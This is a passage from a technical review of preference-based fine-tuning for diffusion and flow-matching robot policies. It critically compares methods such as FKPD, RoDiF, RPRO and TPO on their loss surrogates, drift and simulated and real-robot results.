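The loss no longer contains the factor that normally makes a pair's influence fade as its margin grows. This may explain why success on Door Open changed so little with the temperature $\beta$ (79.3% at $\beta = 10$, 84.3% at 500 and 81.7% at 5,000). In a nearly linear loss, $\beta$ mostly rescales the gradient, and Adam, the optimiser they used, largely cancels such rescaling.

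The segments in the pairs come from the same dataset as the imitation term, so $\bar e_D$ is roughly the average of the errors on preferred and rejected segments. Substituting this gives

$$\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)e^w - \Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)e^l .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the pull towards preferred segments is three times as strong as the push away from rejected ones. With $\lambda = 2$, the push disappears, leaving only imitation of the preferred segments. Shan and colleagues used $\lambda = 2$ on all the D4RL tasks, including the three in the ablation where FKPD's advantage was largest.

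This is an approximation for an average over pairs, and it assumes that the log-sigmoid is also nearly linear on D4RL. If the approximation holds, FKPD avoided the collapse by removing most of the incentive to denoise rejected segments badly. The D4RL results would then provide little evidence that learning from rejected behaviour helps. Shan and colleagues tested a baseline that imitates preferred segments, and it scored well below FKPD on most tasks. However, they don't say whether that baseline used a diffusion policy.

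### Diffusion-DPO inside a longer sequence

In *Maximize Your Diffusion*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) used the Diffusion-DPO loss in one of several training stages. They started with a diffusion model trained on recorded data, then applied reinforcement learning, DPO and supervised training on high-reward samples. They repeated the sequence and saw diminishing returns after two or three passes. A separately trained model at the end turned the generated samples into ones with higher expected reward.

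The preference between the two samples in each pair came from a learned Q-function, which estimates the future reward of an action, rather than from a person. The same function helped choose actions at run time, so an error in it could affect both training and evaluation.

The full procedure raised average return by 43.0% across Huh and Mohapatra's planning models, which generate future states as well as actions. For example, a model trained on one Hopper dataset improved from 52.5 to 107.2. A diffusion policy on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, improved from 0.42 to 1.0. But Huh and Mohapatra report results only before and after the full procedure, so we can't tell whether the DPO stage helped, did nothing or undid some of the gains from reinforcement learning. They also observed sudden training failures, especially during reinforcement learning, but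 left these out of the results, which therefore understate how unstable the procedure is.

Their experiments show the policies moving away from the original data. The standard deviation of returns fell from 38.1% to 5.3% on average, which they attribute to a narrower distribution of behaviour. On the D4RL tasks, adding a term that rewards variety reduced the improvement in return from 32.2% to 20.3%, so some of the narrowing was useful.

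They also built a one-dimensional navigation task and measured how well the trained policy still reproduced the actions in its data. The match worsened most when the data came from random behaviour, where the return of one policy rose from 1.10 to 3.91. With expert data, the match stayed about the same and the return rose only from 5.43 to 5.80. Moving away from a bad reference is desirable, so distance from the reference is a useful warning only when the reference is good.

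### Comparing recorded denoising chains

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, avoid denoising losses altogether and use the denoising-chain likelihood. Like Ren and colleagues, they combine denoising and robot control into a single decision process, but here one action covers the whole denoising chain instead of a single step. The state consists of the robot's observation and the initial noise $a^K$. The margin for a pair is

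$$m = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a_w^{k-1}\mid a_w^k,s)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w^{k-1}\mid a_w^k,s)} - \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a_l^{k-1}\mid a_l^k,s)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l^{k-1}\mid a_l^k,s)} .$$

The derivation requires both chains to start from the same observation and the same initial noise, because otherwise the normalising constant $Z$ does not cancel. In practice, Vatsa and colleagues compare whole trajectories by pairing each step of the preferred one with the same-numbered step of the rejected one, although the robot is usually in a different state in each. They assume that every step of the preferred trajectory is likely to be better than its counterpart, so the method replaces one approximation with another.

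RoDiF also changes the loss to tolerate wrong labels. Each comparison $i$ contributes a vote $\sigma(m_i)$ between 0 and 1, and the loss asks the total to reach a quota:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RoDiF}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(m_i) - \nu(1-\gamma)N\Big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\gamma$ is the share of labels that the policy may ignore, and $\nu$ is a constant close to 1. A comparison affects the vote total most when its margin is near zero. At a margin of −6, where the policy strongly contradicts the label, the slope of the vote is only 0.0025, so the label has almost no effect. In ordinary DPO, the same label would have nearly the greatest possible effect.

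Vatsa and colleagues tested the method on five tasks from D3IL, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks that people have demonstrated in several ways. For each task they chose one way, or mode, as the preferred one. In Avoid, for example, the robot has to pass the obstacles on the left. With correct labels, they report:

| Task | Success before | Success after | Preferred mode before | Preferred mode after |
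|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 78.0% | 88.0% | 20.3% | 88.0% |
| Pushing | 57.7% | 52.6% | 19.6% | 68.2% |
| Sorting | 82.0% | 83.9% | 22.8% | 38.2% |
| Aligning | 5.0% | 12.0% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Stacking | 23.0% | 28.8% | 26.1% | 51.7% |

The preferred mode became more common in all five tasks, including four where its starting share was below 27%. This is good evidence that preference training can change which of several learned behaviours a diffusion policy uses. The changes in success rate are less certain. Aligning and Stacking used only 20 evaluation runs each, so a single run changes the success rate by five percentage points. Pushing used 100 runs, for which sampling error alone is about five points, though the reported spread between evaluations was only one to two points.

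The chain likelihood did not prevent damage from excessive updates. On Avoid, with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, $\beta = 0.1$ worked best. At $\beta = 1$ the policy stayed in its original mode, and very small values made the motion less smooth and led to collisions. Drift can therefore occur without a denoising-loss surrogate, although the reversed labels may have contributed here. Vatsa and colleagues also tested three preference losses designed for language models. With correct labels, the success rates were 76% for CPO, 65% for IPO and 43% for SimPO. They don't name the task, but it is probably Avoid, because RoDiF's own scores match those reported for Avoid. The policy succeeded on Avoid 78% of the time before preference training.

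Vatsa and colleagues criticise FKPD because its approximations introduce bias, and present the chain likelihood as a way to reduce that bias, but they don't include FKPD in any experiment. Their ordinary DPO baseline also uses the chain likelihood, so the results show the benefit of the vote-based loss when labels are wrong. They don't test whether a chain likelihood trains better policies than a denoising loss.

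RoDiF's margin can also grow without the preferred action becoming more likely, because a chain likelihood is the probability of only one denoising route to the action. If two routes lead to the same action with probability 10% each, and training changes these to 19% and 1%, the first route's log-ratio rises by 0.64, but the action's probability stays at 20%.

Because the method needs recorded chains, the policy has to produce the preferred behaviour itself. Avoid used 20 preferred trajectories, which would take about 100 attempts to collect from a policy that takes the preferred route 20% of the time and about 2,000 from one that takes it 1% of the time.

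### A learned reward with a penalty on the policy's own samples

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on human preferences instead of using DPO. For each preference, a person compared 1,024 pairs of individual states. The researchers then trained the diffusion policy with reinforcement learning, using the step probabilities of its own denoising runs. They also penalised the KL divergence between whole denoising chains, estimated from the policy's current samples.

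In Push-T, the new preference was to keep the robot out of one corner of the workspace. The policy learned to take another route, but its success rate fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run grew from 58 to 120 steps. In a block-stacking task, a preference for centred blocks reduced the final offset from 3.91 cm to 0.94 cm and raised success from 88% to 92%. A preference for aligned edges raised success to 96%. Chen and colleagues explain that the stacking preferences agreed with the original task, whereas avoiding the corner made Push-T harder.

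On Push-T, success dropped sharply when the KL penalty was too weak, because the policy learned the new reward at the expense of the task. The reward model covers only the new preference, so only the penalty preserves the original skill. When the penalty was too strong, the policy hardly changed. The best weight was less clear for stacking. These tests use no denoising-loss surrogate, so they confirm that a policy can forget its task during preference training even when the penalty measures its current behaviour.

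### Measuring drift as a distance between actions

Another way to anchor a policy is to measure how far its actions have moved from the reference's, which requires no likelihood. The squared Wasserstein distance measures this as the smallest average squared distance the reference's actions would have to move to become the trained policy's actions.

Flow-matching policies that sample deterministically offer a simple estimate. For the same observation $s$ and noise $\epsilon$, both policies generate an action, and one averages the squared difference:

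$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\big\|a_\theta(\epsilon,s) - a_{\mathrm{ref}}(\epsilon,s)\big\|^2 .$$

The squared distance $d^2$ is never smaller than the squared Wasserstein distance, so it can't underestimate drift. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the policy's mean moved by 1.30 and its velocity field gained a rotation of one radian, but the denoising losses gave a divergence estimate of zero. The squared Wasserstein distance in that example is 1.69, and $d^2$ is 3.53. Here $d^2$ overestimates the squared Wasserstein distance because the rotation changes which action each noise sample maps to.

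Like self-distillation, such an anchor could be added to offline DPO. The anchor requires running the full sampler, and training through all ten steps of a policy like Wu and colleagues' would take much more computation than evaluating a single denoising error.

Physical distance is not always a good measure of harm. Suppose the left and right routes around an obstacle are 10 cm apart, and training moves 48.5% of the policy's choices from right to left. The squared Wasserstein distance is about 48.5 cm², although both routes are safe. Shifting every action by 1 cm gives a squared distance of only 1 cm², even if the shift makes the robot hit the obstacle. A distance penalty would therefore discourage the change of mode that Vatsa and colleagues wanted in Avoid, while allowing small errors that ruin a precise insertion. A KL penalty discourages the change of mode less, because it depends on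 how probable the actions were under the reference and not on how far apart they are.

### Limits of the simulated evidence

None of these experiments tests the surrogate on human corrections, where it is most doubtful. In FKPD, both segments of each pair come from the dataset that the policy learned to imitate. Huh and Mohapatra rank samples with a learned function.

The policies in the FKPD experiments are also small. They observe joint states instead of camera images, and each learns one task. A Gaussian policy with three action dimensions, as in Hopper, allows only three independent linear rotations at each noise level, far fewer than one with 1,000 dimensions. Tests on small action spaces may therefore understate how much of the loss a large robot policy could reduce through the likelihood gap.

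Success rates in simulation also don't measure some of the damage that matters on hardware. A simulated robot that reaches its goal with a jerky motion counts as successful, and one that collides can start again from a clean state. On a real robot, the same motion could knock a plug out of the gripper, and the policy would have to continue from there.

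## Evidence from real robots

In one set of experiments on a physical robot, the results of preference training with a denoising loss varied widely between methods. With the full method of Wu and colleagues, a two-armed robot completed between 92% and 99% of its attempts at four tasks. With plain DPO, it completed one of those tasks in 13% of attempts from familiar starting positions and 5% from unfamiliar ones.

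### Three rounds of corrections

Wu and colleagues first trained $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, two flow-matching VLAs from Physical Intelligence, on 298 to 773 demonstrations of each task. The four tasks were placing two cosmetic containers in a holder, capping a pen in mid-air, plugging in a USB lamp, and packing a pencil case. Packing the pencil case takes six stages, including unzipping the soft fabric, dropping in a pen, and closing the zip.

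Operators then corrected the current policy 30 to 89 times per task in each of three rounds, and each round of training took 25,000 steps. In the first round, 80% of every batch came from the new corrections and 20% from the demonstrations. In the next two rounds, each batch contained 70% new corrections, 15% older ones and 15% demonstrations.

For states along a failed motion, the preferred action chunk is partly synthetic. Its first 35 steps (0.7 seconds) return the robot to the corrected path, and its last 15 follow that path. No synthetic chunk starts in the final second of the failed motion, when the plug may already be touching the socket. Wu and colleagues saw no failures they could trace to the synthetic motions.

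Their loss, RPRO, adds two terms to the plain preference loss. An imitation term lowers the denoising loss on the preferred action, and a proximal regulariser penalises implicit rewards far from zero. They compared RPRO with four alternatives:

- DAgger adds the corrections to the demonstrations and imitates them all.
- DAgger-Buffered also only imitates, but samples new corrections as often as RPRO does.
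- $\pi_{0.6}^*$ gives the policy a good-or-bad label as an extra input during training, then sets the label to "good" at run time.
- TPO applies the RPRO loss to whole trajectories instead of single states.

The table gives success rates in percent after three rounds, with $\pi_0$ before the slash and $\pi_{0.5}$ after it.

| Method | Packaging | Pen cap | USB | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
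| DAgger | 88 / 86 | 83 / 86 | 80 / 82 | 83 / 85 |
| DAgger-Buffered | 90 / 93 | 89 / 92 | 85 / 89 | 89 / 87 |
| $\pi_{0.6}^*$ | 94 / 92 | 91 / 94 | 90 / 93 | 90 / 88 |
| TPO | 92 / 95 | 94 / 93 | 87 / 91 | 88 / 90 |
| RPRO | 99 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 92 / 95 | 93 / 93 |

RPRO had the highest success rate in every column and was the fastest. With $\pi_{0.5}$, it finished the packaging task in 17 seconds on average, compared with 23 to 30 seconds for the alternatives.

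The paper gives inconsistent run counts. It reports 100 runs for each of three training seeds in its main results, but its significance tests use 100 runs in total for each percentage, pooled over the seeds. With 100 runs, a lead of 95% to 93% could easily be due to chance. The lead over each alternative is still statistically clear across all eight combinations of task and base model, even with the smaller count. The tests assume that all runs are independent, but runs from the same trained policy share its strengths and faults.

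RPRO succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 89% for DAgger-Buffered and 84% for DAgger. About five of the 12 percentage points between RPRO and DAgger therefore come from sampling new corrections more often, which needs no preference loss. The other seven are evidence that RPRO's loss improves on imitation. These results do not test plain DPO, because RPRO and TPO, the two methods here that use a likelihood surrogate, both include the regulariser and the imitation term.

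### Whole trajectories or single states

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO) in *GRAPE*. They used it to train OpenVLA, which outputs actions as tokens. This let them compute its log-likelihoods exactly and sum them over a trajectory. They ranked the robot's attempts by combining task success, the policy's log-likelihood for the attempt, and a cost for each stage of the task. A language model wrote the cost functions, using key points that a vision model found in the scene.

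In 300 real-robot trials over 30 tasks, TPO succeeded 50.3% of the time, DPO on single steps 39.3%, and imitation alone 32.3%. Preference training can therefore improve a robot policy when the likelihoods are exact, and comparing whole trajectories worked better than comparing single steps.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite, with comparisons of single states beating TPO by three to seven percentage points in every combination of task and base model. Their version of TPO adds up noisy estimates of denoising losses, while the original uses exact log-likelihoods. Whole trajectories also take so much memory that Wu and colleagues could train on only some of the states.

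The way the pairs were collected may matter more. A correction and a failure that begin in the same state can be compared directly at that point. Two separate attempts soon reach different states, which makes it harder to say which single action was better. The outcome of the whole attempt may then be a more reliable signal. The two results are compatible if the best unit of comparison depends on the data, though neither paper tests this.

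### The collapse under plain DPO

To separate the effects of the parts of the loss, Wu and colleagues trained five versions on the packaging task for one round. They ran each version 100 times from starting positions like those in the demonstrations, and 100 times with the objects in regions the demonstrations never covered. They do not say which base model they used.

| Loss | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
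|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and regulariser (PRO) | 88% | 81% |
| All three (RPRO) | 94% | 91% |

Under plain DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred actions kept falling, reaching around −100, while the margin stayed positive. If this run used the same $\beta$ of 3.5 as the full method, the denoising loss on the corrections rose by about 57. The formula sums the squared errors of all 1,000 numbers in a chunk, so the average rise is 0.057 per number. If the training code averaged the errors instead, as is common, the rise would be 57 per number, whereas a network that always predicts zero velocity has an error of only about 2 on normalised actions.

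Adding imitation to the plain preference loss kept the preferred reward high, but the rejected reward still fell without any visible limit. Success rates were slightly lower than with imitation alone, by amounts that could be due to chance, so the preference loss added no measurable benefit. RPRO clearly outperformed imitation from unfamiliar positions (91% against 75%), but its lead from familiar positions was small enough to be due to chance.

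Wu and colleagues credit this improvement to the rejected actions, which teach the policy what to avoid. But unlike imitation, RPRO also has the regulariser, which keeps the policy's denoising losses close to the reference's. That could itself help the policy retain skills it needs in unfamiliar positions. The ablation doesn't include a run with imitation and the regulariser but no preference loss, so it can't separate the two explanations.

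### Possible causes of the collapse

Wu and colleagues blame what they call likelihood underdetermination, the weakness in the DPO loss that allows likelihood displacement even with exact likelihoods. This explanation is plausible here because the rejected chunks often resemble the preferred ones. At the start of a failed motion, just after the point to which the operator rewound the robot, the robot's action may have very little wrong with it.

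The evidence doesn't establish this cause, because the true likelihoods weren't calculated in the experiment. As in the simulated tests of Shan and colleagues, the low success rate shows that the change did some harm, but it doesn't rule out a change in the likelihood gap. A network that denoises badly around the stored actions may generate poor motions without having learned which of the two actions people preferred.

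The run with DPO and imitation is weak evidence of surrogate exploitation. Its loss on the rejected actions rose enormously, but the robot did no better than with imitation alone. If the failed motions had become as unlikely as the surrogate implied, one might expect fewer failures. Exploitation would produce a large margin with little change in behaviour, but imitation may already have removed the recorded failures, or the policy may have replaced them with new ones.

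The comparison is also confounded, because plain DPO gets no gradient when the preferred and rejected actions are the same, as they are in the demonstrations and at states along a corrected motion. It therefore learned only from states along the failed motions, and the demonstrations in its batches did nothing to preserve the original skill.

All the other versions did learn from these demonstrations. Imitation fits the demonstrated actions, and the regulariser keeps the denoising losses on those actions close to the reference policy's. The jump from 13% to 88% when the regulariser is added may therefore come as much from the demonstrations as from any effect on the preference pairs. Applying the regulariser only to the demonstrations would test this.

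Training length could also matter. The standard first round on the packaging task draws 500,000 training samples, about 400,000 of them from only 40 recorded corrections. The robot policy trained with plain DPO might have been useful at some point before it collapsed, as Yang and colleagues' video model was.

Computing the true likelihoods of a few stored pairs before and after training would help distinguish displacement from exploitation. A simpler check, which needs no likelihoods, is to have the trained policy generate many chunks for a stored observation and measure whether they lie closer to the correction or to the failure. This would show whether the policy had learned the preference, even if it didn't explain the change in the loss.

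### What the proximal regulariser limits

The regulariser comes from Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), which Guo, Li and Chen developed for language models. PRO splits the DPO loss into a comparison between the two stored answers and a regulariser that involves a single stand-in for all other answers. For continuous actions, Wu and colleagues set the stand-in's implicit reward to zero. This leaves

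$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = -\frac12\sum_{a\in\{a^w,a^l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r_\theta(s,a)) + \log\sigma(-r_\theta(s,a))\big].$$

For each stored action, this is the loss for a comparison in which the action and the stand-in each win half the time. It is lowest when the reward is zero and grows roughly as half the reward's absolute value. A reward of −100 gives a loss of 50, whereas widening the margin from zero to infinity reduces the DPO loss by only 0.69. The runaway rewards seen under plain DPO would therefore raise the total loss.

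The following calculations are new and show where the margin would stop. Suppose first that training could set both rewards freely. By symmetry, the best rewards are $x$ for the preferred action and $-x$ for the rejected one, where

$$\sigma(-2x) = \sigma(x) - \tfrac12 .$$

The solution is $x \approx 0.76$, which gives a margin of about 1.5. If training can change only the rejected reward, the best margin is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

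In the earlier example of a rotating velocity field, the rotation widens the margin without changing any action's likelihood. Both rewards fall as the rotation speeds up. At margin $m$, the reward is $-\frac23 m$ for the preferred action and $-\frac53 m$ for the rejected one.

| What training can change | Best margin, plain DPO | Best margin with the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards, freely | No limit | 1.5 |
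| Only the rejected reward | No limit | 1.1 |
| Only the rotation | No limit | 0.5 |

The regulariser stops the exploitation early but doesn't remove it. At $\beta = 3.5$, the false margin of 0.5 corresponds to a turn of about 30 degrees. It also anchors the surrogate rather than the likelihood, so if an action's log-likelihood and likelihood gap both fall by 5, the surrogate and the penalty stay the same.

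The full RPRO loss gives imitation a weight of 1 and the other two terms a weight of one third each. At $\beta = 3.5$, imitation pushes the preferred reward up more than three times as hard as the regulariser can push it down, so the regulariser acts mainly on the rejected action. If the two rewards could move independently and the preferred one were not negative, the rejected one would settle no lower than −1.1, and its denoising loss would rise by at most 0.63. RPRO is then close to imitation with a small, limited push away from the failure.

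With the same weights, imitating the preferred action is enough to stop the rotation from reducing the total loss, even without the regulariser. Starting from the reference, a change that raises the denoising loss on both actions reduces the total loss only if the rise is at least 4.4 times as large for the rejected action as for the preferred one. For the rotation, the ratio is 2.5. A large network can change its predictions near one action with less effect on the other, and the run with DPO and imitation suggests that this happened. In that run, the rejected reward kept falling while the preferred reward stayed high, so imitation alone didn't limit the fall as the regulariser does.

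### Drift from round to round

The reference is replaced after each round, so the regulariser keeps the policy close to its latest version rather than the original. Later batches still include corrections from the first round, so the same pair can gain a new margin each round. If the rewards could move freely, three rounds would give that pair a total margin of about 4.5 relative to the initial policy.

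Exploitation can build up in the same way. In the rotation example, each round adds 0.5 to the false margin, so it reaches 1.5 after three rounds. Later rounds also start more easily than the first, because the average gradient is zero only when there is no rotation yet.

The final success rates show no visible damage from drift on the trained tasks, but they don't show how far the policies moved from the original reference. Wu and colleagues report no measurement of that distance. They also did not test whether a policy trained on one task lost the broader abilities of its base model.

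In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that Diffusion-DPO, a baseline, was unstable when they ran it over several rounds in simulation. They observed that the loss could fall because denoising error rose on rejected samples, without any improvement on preferred ones. They therefore added a cap, so that once the error on a rejected sample is 0.02 above the reference model's, raising it further no longer reduces the preference loss and incurs a penalty.

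Training became much more stable, but the cap may not be the only cause, because Rho and colleagues also clipped the gradients and averaged the weights over time. With their $\beta$ of 1, the rejected action can add at most 0.02 to the margin, which leaves the method close to imitation. They also replace the reference every round, so the cap starts again from the current error, and five rounds could raise the error on the same rejected sample by 0.10.

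### Other studies on hardware

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) also apply the Flow-DPO loss to a VLA's flow-matching action head in *NORA-1.5*. They rank the model's own actions by a world model's prediction of the result and by distance from a demonstrated action. In simulation, this raised average success from 77.9% to 82.8% on one set of tests, from 70.7% to 71.9% on another and from 94.5% to 95.0% on a third. The policy did not collapse, and its preference pairs came from its own samples, which should suit the surrogate better than an operator's corrections.

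Their real-robot test of DPO used a version of the model that outputs action tokens, because the flow-matching head had performed worse with the small amount of real-robot data. Over 13 tasks with ten trials each, DPO raised success from 56.9% to 70.0% with the best of three ranking rules, and to 61.5% and 57.7% with the others. The likelihoods of action tokens can be computed directly, so this gain is not evidence about using denoising losses as likelihood surrogates.

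Hung and colleagues argue that DPO suits flow-matching heads because it learns from preferences and doesn't need exact likelihoods. However, their version depends on using denoising errors in place of the likelihoods.

Two further hardware studies use preferences without a likelihood surrogate. The main method of Rho and colleagues trains a policy in two modes, one on all successful runs and one on the runs that the user liked best. Both modes learn by ordinary denoising, so training never rewards bad predictions. At run time, the robot exaggerates the difference between the two velocity fields:

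$$v = v_{\mathrm{all}} + 5\,(v_{\mathrm{preferred}} - v_{\mathrm{all}}).$$

When a real arm moved a cube to a plate, three rounds of 50 runs raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, as the user wanted. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, stronger steering lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points on some tasks. A policy can therefore become less successful as it moves away from its starting behaviour, even when it is trained without a likelihood surrogate.

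Tang and colleagues steer a frozen policy with the gradient of a preference model. They train that model with a penalty on large gradients at the intervention pairs and on any gradient near demonstrated actions, which directly limits the steering and leaves routine motions mostly unchanged. On four insertion tasks with a Franka arm, the frozen policy succeeded in 69% of 200 runs, imitation of the interventions in 84.5%, and preference guidance in 90.5%. Preference guidance had 12 more successes than imitation, which suggests an advantage but could be due to chance.

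These figures can't be ranked against RPRO's because the robots and tasks differ. The closest direct comparison is with $\pi_{0.6}^*$, which also avoids the surrogate. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it averaged 91.5%, against 96% for RPRO. They used a simplified version of $\pi_{0.6}^*$ that takes its labels from the operators' corrections and omits the value function that the original learns. The result favours RPRO on this data, but it doesn't show whether preference training needs a likelihood surrogate.

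All of these hardware results come from controlled trials, which provide little evidence about rare faults. In RPRO's tests, the objects started in marked regions with small random changes. A dangerous motion that occurs in one run in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 runs and a 74% chance in 300. Success rates also omit near misses and excessive contact forces. Even ordinary failures would be frequent in daily use, since a robot with RPRO's success rate on the USB task would fail 50 to 80 times in 1,000 insertions.
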